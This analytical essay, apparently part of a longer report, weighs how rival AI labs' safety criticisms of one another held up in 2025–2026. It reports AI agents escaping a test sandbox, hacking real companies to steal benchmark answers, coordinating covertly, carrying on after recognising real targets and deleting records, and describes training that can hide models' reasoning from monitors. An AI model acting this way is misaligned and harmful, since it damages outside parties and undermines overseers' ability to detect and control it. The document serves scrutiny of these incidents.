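The cards' emphasis has also changed. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, and it puts coding and office work ahead of the safety results. The safety results are still fairly extensive. Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests when testers used jailbreaks. On xAI's own hacking test, it complied with 7.8% of harmful requests, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

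xAI designed that hacking test and graded it, so its favourable comparison deserves the same caution as Anthropic's private test of DeepSeek. Another comparison in the card shows how such figures can mislead. xAI gave Opus 4.8 a score of zero at reproducing known software flaws, explaining in a footnote that the model had refused to try. A month later, in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), it instead used the results that other developers had published for their models without safeguards, and Opus 4.8's score rose to 78.1%, almost level with Grok's.

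The Grok 4.6 card is the best of the series. xAI released it on the same day as the model, as SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) confirms. Outside evaluators, again unnamed, received a version without restrictions and corroborated xAI's findings on hacking. SpaceXAI reported several results that had got worse since Grok 4.5, including compliance with self-harm requests (from 0.50% to 0.84%) and with one standard set of jailbreaks (from 1.5% to 3.9%). Five days later it corrected four sets of results and listed the corrections at the front of the card, which suggests that it did not publish the card only for show.

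Comparisons across the whole series are difficult because xAI has changed its tests. Grok 4 scored 43% for dishonesty and Grok 4.5 scored 0.67%, but in the meantime xAI had stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. xAI has also changed how it interprets the virology results. In 2025, it treated scores of 60% and 71% as expert-level ability and a reason for concern. In 2026, it reported 65.5% and 67.4% for newer models and described them as below its safety thresholds, with "limited actionable uplift" for a trained person. The 2025 figures covered only the questions without images, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the models do not seem to have become much less knowledgeable, and xAI now describes the danger in milder terms.

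Grok 4.7 uses a new and larger base model, so a full report matters more than it did for an update. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) has two paragraphs on safety. The company claims an entirely new set of safeguards, calls the model the strongest it has tested at refusing and resisting jailbreaks, and says it lets through 3.3% of risky requests on a new version of the hacking test. The announcement does not mention a model card. One may exist, since xAI keeps its cards on a separate site, but a customer reading the announcement would not learn where to find it. Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November 2026, when Musk was planning a limited rollout for later that week, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

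### The image scandal of early 2026

xAI's worst known failure since July 2025 involved pictures, which neither Marks nor Barak had mentioned. In late December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women with requests that Grok undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. X had once sued the group, so the group had reason to dislike the company, and its definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear as well as nudity. Even if the true number was a fraction of the estimate, the scale of the abuse was very large.

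X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later it said it would stop all users from using Grok to edit real people into revealing clothing. In early February, Reuters reporters could still obtain sexualised pictures of people who had not consented. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access after X promised safeguards. The British communications regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general also opened investigations in January.

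Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment*, published on 22 January 2026, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Reviewers from the American nonprofit, which rates media for families, tried the mobile app, the website and the account on X, and criticized the product's age checks and moderation. At the time, Apple's store rated the app as suitable for 13-year-olds.

xAI did not need advanced research to foresee any of this. "Nudify" apps had been notorious for years, and one employee with a photograph and ten minutes could have found the problem. The episode therefore supports Barak's view that xAI was weak at routine work such as testing a feature and watching what happens after release. It also shows how little a model card may tell readers about a company's conduct. In the Grok 4.1 card, six weeks earlier, xAI had listed input filters against child sexual abuse material. That card covered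 a language model, and the abuse came through an image tool.

The scandal is poor evidence about the risks that most concerned Marks. A company could fail to protect women from harassment and still test carefully whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, perhaps because its leaders cared about only the second danger. But xAI's failure continued for weeks after it became public, so it is harder to excuse as an oversight than the antisemitic posts of July 2025.

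### What former employees reported

The first detailed public accounts of safety work inside xAI came from people who had left or were speaking anonymously. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people with safety responsibilities had left in the weeks before the scandal grew, from a team that was already small compared with its competitors' teams. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In February, former employees told The Verge that safety had little standing in the company. One called it "a dead org", and another said that Musk was trying to make Grok less restrained because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

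Musk answered on X that safety was everyone's job at his companies, not a separate department's. That approach is defensible if everyone does the job, but shared responsibility works badly for tasks that nobody enjoys and that delay a launch. The image tool suggests that nobody at xAI had done them. His reply also does little to contradict the reports of a very small team.

These people saw the company from inside, so their accounts are better evidence about its culture than anything a rival's researcher could have written in July 2025. But readers cannot tell whether the anonymous sources in different newspapers were different people, or whether they had left on bad terms. Reporters also had little reason to quote a former employee who thought safety at xAI was adequate. The claim about the team's size is the most useful, because xAI could have refuted it by giving the actual number.

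The founders' departures are weaker evidence. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within two days of each other in February 2026, by which time half of xAI's 12 founders had gone. Neither publicly blamed the company's approach to safety, and people often leave after a merger. Babuschkin had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research, among other things, which shows an interest in safety but not a complaint about xAI.

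### The safety index grades

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D− in its first safety index, in December 2024, and a D in both July and December 2025. Each grade combines documentation, conduct and, indirectly, culture. Musk gave the institute money in its early years and has advised it, so it is difficult to attribute xAI's poor grades to hostility towards him.

The July 2025 grade is independent of what Marks and Barak wrote, because the panel had finished scoring before they posted. The December grade may not be, because its reviewers work in the same small field and had probably read the criticism or the press coverage of it. The criticism may have lowered their opinion of xAI, but it may also have prompted xAI's new framework and model cards, which the reviewers also considered and which could have raised the score. Citing the December index as separate confirmation of Marks's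 complaint therefore risks counting part of the same evidence twice.

xAI's letter grade stayed the same after it began publishing cards, which suggests the panel did not think publication had changed much else. But letter grades are coarse, and the December edition came out before the image scandal and the former employees' accounts.

### Whether the criticism changed anything

Researchers at two competitors criticized xAI, newspapers repeated the criticism, and within six weeks xAI had published its first model card. The criticism may have prompted this, but several other things also pushed the company toward publishing that summer.

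xAI had promised the framework long before. It had agreed in Seoul to publish one, and in February 2025 xAI (2025) released a draft, saying that a new version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline in May, so by August it was overdue on a promise that had nothing to do with Grok 4. At most, the criticism can have made the framework arrive sooner.

The card is more plausibly an effect of the criticism, but European law is a strong competing explanation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, two days after xAI said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. xAI specified in the Grok 4 card that its results covered the products available to customers "including in the EU". Members of Congress had also requested written answers about testing, due by 11 August. xAI also wanted to sell Grok to businesses, which often require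 such a document before they buy. Microsoft's catalogue entry directs customers to xAI's card.

Later revisions also follow the law closely. xAI replaced its framework on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect (xAI, 2025), and the June 2026 version borrows terms from the European code (xAI, 2026). The critics may have contributed indirectly, since publicity about missing reports helps legislators who want to require them, but nobody has shown that these posts had that effect.

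An outsider cannot establish that the criticism caused xAI to publish the card without knowing what xAI would have done otherwise. An employee's account of the decision or an internal draft from before 13 July would help. So would a comparison with a similar company that faced the same laws but no public complaint, though no other company resembles xAI very closely. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to think that the criticism helped a little, mainly by making continued silence more embarrassing. It does not seem to have led xAI to publish on time afterward, given what happened with Grok 4.5.

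xAI's openness in other areas improved less. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores developers on what they disclose, gave the company no credit for how it tells people that it trains models on data from their use of its products. No competitor's researcher had made an issue of that in July 2025.

### A verdict on each claim

None of the ten claims has turned out to be false, but later evidence has fully confirmed only the ones that outsiders could already check in July 2025.

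| Claim in July 2025 | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| xAI published no system card and no evaluation results | Confirmed | The first card came six weeks after the release |
| Other frontier developers publish at least some evaluations | Confirmed as usual practice | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was an exception |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions | Confirmed | xAI admitted it and changed the prompt |
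| Grok gives advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods | Confirmed for July 2025 | The LessWrong test showed willingness to answer; nobody established that the advice would work |
| DeepSeek's R1 resists harmful requests more than Grok | Unresolved | No published test gave both models the same requests at the time |
| Other labs assess safety before release and xAI does not | Confirmed on documentation, unresolved on testing | xAI has not said when it tested Grok 4 |
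| xAI may not have done any safety training | Unresolved | xAI mentioned such training in August but did not describe it |
| Companion mode tries to amplify emotional dependence | Unresolved | The design encourages attachment, but its effects and xAI's aims remain unproven |
| Neglecting safety now will leave the industry unready for bigger risks | Unresolved | The image scandal showed poor preparation for a familiar risk, not a catastrophic one |
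| xAI acted recklessly or irresponsibly | A judgement, now better supported | The image scandal and the former employees' accounts point the same way |

The conclusion that xAI had a poor safety culture rests mostly on evidence that emerged after Marks and Barak posted their criticism. In July 2025, they could prove that a document was missing and that a chatbot behaved badly. The case became reasonably strong only in early 2026, when former employees described the company and an obvious abuse went on for weeks. Marks and Barak pointed in the right direction, but a reader who took their posts as proof of a poor safety culture would have been right partly by luck.

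## Criticism between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Critics of xAI could point to a missing document, but OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long safety reports, so their people usually argue about judgement when they criticize each other. They dispute, for example, whether anyone inside the other company could stop its leaders or whether its warnings are sincere. These claims are harder for outsiders to check. In 2026, however, the two companies twice made similar mistakes, so their behavior can be compared.

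### Achiam's remark about Anthropic's governance

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's governance was untested. He said he did not mean this as criticism. Andreas Kirsch replied by bringing up OpenAI's own record.

A company's governance consists of the boards, trustees and rules that determine who can overrule its management. Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to choose a majority of the directors. Such a trust is really tested only when its members want to stop something that management wants to do. No such conflict was publicly known when Achiam wrote, so his claim was fair as far as outsiders could tell, though he could not have ruled out a private one.

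The closest thing to a test came a few months earlier, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that when the company would not give way, the Trump administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic's leaders showed that they would accept a large loss for a principle. But Amodei led the refusal himself, so nobody had to overrule him, and the episode is weak evidence of what the trust would do if he wanted something reckless. The delay to Anthropic's next model in November is weak evidence for the same reason, since he announced that himself too.

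The best-known episode in OpenAI's record is its board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. This undermines any suggestion that OpenAI is the safer choice, but it doesn't refute Achiam, because OpenAI's failings cannot show that Anthropic's trust would hold up. OpenAI has since reorganised, so its present structure is largely untested too.

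Achiam's use of the word "untested" matters more than his disclaimer, which, like Barak's, is no reason to believe him more. The word describes a gap in the evidence without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so his remark barely counts as criticism of a rival. "Untested" is also specific enough to argue about, unlike "reckless".

Few other current employees of either lab seem to have publicly criticized the other's safety practices in 2026. Google DeepMind's staff more visibly supported Anthropic than criticized anyone. The scarcity of criticism between OpenAI and Anthropic is a little surprising, given the distrust of rivals that Coxon and Zarkesh described inside Anthropic. Staff may hold back because they have friends at the other company, because their employers discourage public quarrels, or because they doubt their own lab would compare well. The scarcity is therefore weak evidence that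 the two labs' researchers think highly of each other.

### The chief executives' attacks

The chief executives were less restrained. In April 2026, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Claude Mythos, a powerful new model. His phrase implied that Anthropic's warnings were overblown and that it issued them as marketing.

Outsiders could test the first claim against new evidence, and by the end of July it looked weak. A later version, Mythos 5, had attacked real systems during a test. OpenAI had also described a break-in by its own models as "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These incidents make it hard to dismiss the danger as a sales trick, though they don't vindicate everything Anthropic said about Mythos. The claim about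 motive remains open, because a true warning can also help sell a product.

People with no frontier model to sell have made similar complaints about Anthropic. In *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the company scares the public, which gives it leverage to get favourable regulation. Many of the other critics were startup founders angry that Anthropic had released competing products. Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto defended Anthropic, calling its fears about freely downloadable frontier models real and widely shared.

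One complaint in that report does concern safety. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos. At first, Fable 5 gave worse answers to some questions about AI development without telling users. Researchers called this anticompetitive and said it made the model's capabilities harder to assess. They had a good point, since an outside tester unaware of the restriction could have underestimated the model. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept refusing flagged requests.

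Amodei attacked OpenAI in a private memo that leaked. On 27 February, within hours of the administration's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei then sent the 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater". He also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's staff "gullible", as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*.

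Outsiders could partly assess the charge of safety theater, which concerns whether the contract would have prevented anything. OpenAI had accepted wording that allowed "any lawful use", but claimed to have made it explicit that domestic surveillance would be unlawful. Sceptics replied that a ban on unlawful surveillance would not cover some practices that most people would call surveillance but the government regards as legal, such as buying commercial data on citizens in bulk.

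Altman soon conceded much of this. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI began adding explicit prohibitions on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. His concession went against his company's interest, which makes it better evidence than anything in Amodei's memo. It also came before the memo leaked on 4 March, so public embarrassment over the memo cannot explain it.

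The charge of lying needs more evidence, because a rushed and badly drafted agreement is equally consistent with haste and wishful thinking. On the day of the agreement, Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that the company hoped to enforce them by technical means, such as keeping its models in the cloud and off autonomous weapons, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the government used them. Altman may have believed that these measures would be as effective as a contractual ban.

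In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and called it an out-of-date assessment, but he did not say which of its claims he no longer believed. He wrote the memo for his own staff and had no public to persuade, so it probably shows what he thought that evening. In it he also told employees, as their chief executive, that a competitor was dishonest, which fits Zarkesh's account of how pessimism about OpenAI persisted at Anthropic.

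### The break-ins of July 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose models were behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to find and exploit software flaws, with the models' safeguards deliberately reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that connected their isolated environment to the outside. They escaped through it, took over a test environment belonging to a customer of another company, and attacked Hugging Face from there.

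Hugging Face's engineers reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July. They concluded, in a report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, that the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions. It reached solutions stored in five datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had also coordinated the attack on a secret message board.

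Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of test environments. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

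OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were not. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network, and each ended up attacking real targets:

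- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

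Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its account, then listed four ways in which its own incidents were different, all favourable to Anthropic. It made this comparison after a week's investigation, and in September it published a longer assessment that undercut much of the comparison.

| Difference Anthropic claimed in July | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| It found the incidents through a proactive review, before the affected organisations noticed | The review had missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August |
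| OpenAI's models exploited a new flaw to escape, while Claude used an open connection | Still true, and the fourth incident had the same cause |
| The incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment | Anthropic now attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment |
| Its most recent model stopped when it realised the target was real | The model kept attacking in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck |

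The third revision matters most because it concerns whether the models themselves behaved badly. In July, Anthropic had concluded that the models believed they were in a simulation, largely because they wrote this in their reasoning. For the September assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original episode with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

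Anthropic now said that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the company had not mentioned in July.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that the newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. It acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Its long system cards therefore did not describe it either.

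The models' behavior still looks worse in OpenAI's incident. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier meant to contain them, and many agents worked together. By its own account, Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in its cases. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes the models' actions as misaligned, so by September neither company was blaming the test environment alone.

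Anthropic did worse on speed of detection. Its earliest known break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, while OpenAI's came to light within days, largely thanks to Hugging Face. OpenAI neglected warnings that its monitoring had produced, whereas Anthropic was not monitoring closely enough to get any. It is hard to say which failure was worse, and people who already dislike one of the companies will tend to judge that company more harshly.

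Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary than OpenAI's. The two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing, and it had a fair chance of escaping discovery if it kept quiet. OpenAI had much less choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was investigating it. But Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement, so calling its review "proactive" overstates its initiative.

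The outside investigations also differed. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the alert of 27 June, the event most relevant to whether OpenAI's staff had been careless. People outside the company had already pressed it for more information. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023, said OpenAI should share "far more details".

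Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic signed it after OpenAI's reports had come out, so it could see what a narrow brief left out.

After Anthropic's first post, Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI was "not uniquely bad" and that both labs had made the same basic mistake of leaving models unsupervised with their safeguards lowered. He thought most other developers, especially xAI, would have done worse, though he offered no evidence about their testing. He also warned against punishing companies for what they disclose. A developer that never searches its records will have no incidents to report, so ranking labs by the number they disclose rewards the ones that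 don't look. In September, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four.

### The training errors

The other pair of mistakes was more technical. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning, often with automated monitors, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. During training, a grader scores the model's work, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. If the grader can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and the developer would lose a way to detect misbehavior. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders.

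Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT) in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* harshly criticized the company for repeating the problem. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6, and an earlier model, Opus 4, had been affected because the company had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid the practice. Redwood thought a few hours of checking would have revealed the larger error and a couple of weeks' work would have produced a process for preventing it, though it called its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation.

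Redwood's criticism shows how to move from a checkable fact to a claim about an organisation. Redwood argued that a company that repeats a known mistake has unreliable processes, which will become dangerous as models become more capable. But it did not regard the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning when it argued that they were safe. Redwood thought the company took more care over the parts its safety case depended on.

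In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. OpenAI then built an automated system to detect such errors, ran it on past training, and found that OpenAI had made them too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes in question. That is less than Anthropic's 8%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, and it was unclear how much of the model's training the 1.5% referred to.

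OpenAI argued that its error had done little harm. It showed that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that a general measure of how well monitors could read the model's reasoning had stayed fairly constant. It also cited experiments in which similar amounts of training had not changed the reasoning much.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. Its author wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. He still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a wish for power, that had appeared only rarely in their reasoning. The general measure might not have detected such a change.

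His conclusion also depended on how much he trusted OpenAI. He wrote that the post was "absolutely not convincing" if readers assumed the company had selected its evidence to reassure them. OpenAI withheld the scale of its training because that information was commercially sensitive, but it showed Redwood an early draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood hoped to do more reviews of this kind, which gave it some reason to stay on good terms with the labs, but its willingness to say how the argument could fail counts in its favour.

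Between Redwood's two posts, an OpenAI researcher could have sincerely cited an independent organisation as evidence that his company was more careful than Anthropic, but he would have been wrong. OpenAI appeared more careful because it had not yet checked. Anthropic had a similar apparent advantage in the week before it searched its transcripts.

### Staff who backed a competitor

OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic against the Pentagon in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter had more than 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on it on 27 February. Engadget counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Nolan put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March.

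In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. By then OpenAI had taken a Pentagon contract after Anthropic lost its own, so commercial loyalty is an even weaker explanation for OpenAI employees' support. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned, saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved "more deliberation than they got".

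These actions are good evidence that the signatories cared about the limits Anthropic had set, but poor evidence that Anthropic's safety work is better than OpenAI's or Google's, because neither the letter nor the brief compared them. In the passage Nolan quotes from the brief, the employees argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness. They also had a reason of their own to object, since the government could use the same label against their employers. Their support embarrassed Amodei, whose critics pointed out that many of the OpenAI staff he had called gullible had signed letters backing his position.

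The largest joint statement was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on slowing automated AI development published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before Anthropic's. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown or blame any company.

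A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff account for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. Some signatories were senior, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

OpenAI was easy to criticize that week, but the letter that 533 people from Anthropic signed did not criticize it. This could have been for practical reasons rather than out of courtesy. A letter that blamed OpenAI would have lost most of its 330 OpenAI signatures and much of its influence in Washington. Anthropic had also found three break-ins of its own by 24 July, although it had not yet announced them. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what either lab's staff think of the other, but it does show that many of them regard the race itself as a danger, whichever company is ahead. Only 18 signatures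 came from outside the four largest groups, so few or no xAI researchers signed.

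## How much weight a rival's accusation deserves

No one has the job of ruling on whether Marks or Achiam was right, but some older industries have a way to settle such disputes. Drug companies in Britain and Sweden can take complaints about a competitor's advertising to a panel, and American companies can sue over a competitor's misleading label. These disputes give some idea of how far to trust a rival's accusations.

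### Complaints between drug companies

Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom*, compared the British and Swedish systems for policing drug advertising. In both countries, the industry's trade association writes the advertising code and sets up a panel to enforce it. The researchers read each system's rules and collected its records from 2004 to 2012. The British panel received 933 complaints and found breaches in 597 cases. The Swedish bodies received 916 and found breaches in 536. Roughly six in ten complaints therefore succeeded, though this figure is approximate because one complaint can produce several cases.

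Rival companies made 26% of the British complaints and 28% of the Swedish ones. Most of the other British complaints came from health professionals (40%) and other individuals (21%). In Sweden, the industry's examiner started 47% of cases himself after reviewing advertisements, while his British counterparts did so only twice in nine years.

The study does not report how often rivals' complaints succeeded compared with other people's, but its figures on serious breaches allow a rough comparison. The British panel made 110 serious rulings, of which 22 came from health professionals' complaints, 21 from other individuals' and 44 from cases in the name of the panel's director. That leaves about 23 for rival companies, the medicines regulator and other organisations combined. About 6% of health professionals' complaints ended in a serious ruling, compared with at most about 9% of rivals' complaints.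 Rivals may also have prompted some of the director's cases, since these included alleged breaches of promises made after earlier rulings. On these numbers, rivals were not clearly better or worse accusers than health professionals.

Rival drug companies do seem to have been good at spotting off-label promotion, which means advertising a drug for a use that regulators have not approved. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* examined 74 British off-label rulings from 2003 to 2012. Rivals' complaints had started 42 of these cases, or 57%, more than twice their share of complaints in general. A drug's approved uses are set out in a public document that a competitor's staff are likely to know well, so an accusation of off-label promotion is close to a checkable claim.

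PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* gives more recent British figures, by source of complaint, for an earlier stage. At this stage the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which runs the panel, decides whether a complaint contains enough to investigate. The table leaves out complaints that turned out not to concern a drug company.

| Who complained in 2025 | Complaints | Number the PMCPA took up |
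|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | 10 | 9 |
| Health professionals | 92 | 61 |
| Members of the public | 40 | 12 |
| Current or former employees and contractors | 13 | 2 |

Rivals did best by a wide margin, although ten complaints is a small sample and a complaint that passes this stage can still fail. Rivals have lawyers, and they know the code and what evidence the panel wants. Employees presumably knew the most but did poorly, which suggests that the results partly reflect how well people presented their complaints. The PMCPA often rejects a complaint for lack of evidence, and it cannot ask for more if the complainant is anonymous and cannot be contacted.

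Many complaints contain several allegations, and the panel rules on each. Among complaints received in 2024, it found at least one breach in 58% of cases but upheld only 35% of the individual allegations. The same caution applies to a thread on X that makes six or seven claims, because proving one does not prove the others.

In Canada, by contrast, *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* found only six recorded complaints under one industry code between 2012 and 2018. Competitors made five of them, and the industry body upheld none. The companies may have complained without good reason, or the body may have been lenient, so the success rate alone doesn't show how sound the complaints were.

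The number of complaints is a poor guide to conduct too. British companies filed 243 complaints about one another in the nine years of the Swedish researchers' study, or 27 a year, but PMCPA's *Annual Report 2022 & 2023* counts seven in 2022 and two in 2023. Companies may be behaving better, settling more disputes privately, or avoiding the fee for losing. *Self-regulation of UK’s pharmaceutical industry* notes that the British code often sets higher standards than its European equivalents and attracts more complaints. In 2023 there were 149 complaints in Britain, 103 in Switzerland, 59 in Sweden and 22 in Germany, but these differences don't show that German drug companies are more honest than British ones.

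### The pomegranate juice case

American courts have considered why anyone should listen to a competitor. Coca-Cola sold a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice, according to vLex's *High Court Says Federal Food, Drug, And Cosmetic Act No Bar*. Most of it was apple and grape juice. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors over false advertising. Coca-Cola replied that its label followed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and that those rules settled the matter.

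In *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that POM's lawsuit against Coca-Cola could go ahead. Part of its reasoning was that competitors know things regulators do not. The FDA does not pursue every objectionable label, and it understands a market less well than the companies that compete in it every day. McDermott Will & Emery's *Competitors Can Bring Suit Against FDA-Regulated Labels* quotes the Court as saying that competitors' awareness of unfair practices may be "far more immediate and accurate" than that of regulators.

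This supports taking Marks and Barak seriously, but only up to a point. The Court was writing about how companies sell products and how customers respond, which a competitor can observe from outside. It did not suggest that POM knew what went on inside Coca-Cola. *Supreme Court Widens Door For Lawsuits Based on Deceptive Labeling* also quotes the Court's distinction between the Lanham Act, which protects commercial interests, and food law, which protects health and safety. The justices did not decide that the label was misleading, but sent the case back to the lower courts, where POM would have to prove it.

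### Why these figures do not transfer

A drug company that wants to complain about a competitor must normally try to settle the matter with it first. That removes some of the weakest complaints, but also some of the strongest, because a competitor that knows it is in the wrong can withdraw the advertisement. If the complaint goes ahead and fails, the company that made it pays a charge, which in Britain in 2025 was £5,000 per failed allegation for members of the trade association. Individuals paid nothing. Marks and Barak did not have to contact xAI before posting, and would have owed nothing if they had been wrong.

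Drug companies also argue about written rules. Among the serious violations, Zetterqvist and colleagues list a British case involving an article that claimed one diabetes drug was "safer to use" with certain medicines than another, although no trial had compared the two. Barak's comparison of Grok with DeepSeek's R1, for which he cited no test, would have had trouble meeting the same standard. But no code defines a good safety culture, so a panel would have no rule for judging the broader accusations.

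To judge a rival's accusation, a reader needs to know how much more often the critic accuses the guilty than the innocent. Even a reliable success rate for rivals' complaints would not show this. In an industry where every company cheats, a critic who picked his targets at random would always be right, but readers would learn nothing from his accusations.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the example that follows, the claim is that a lab has a poor safety culture. The inputs are all assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

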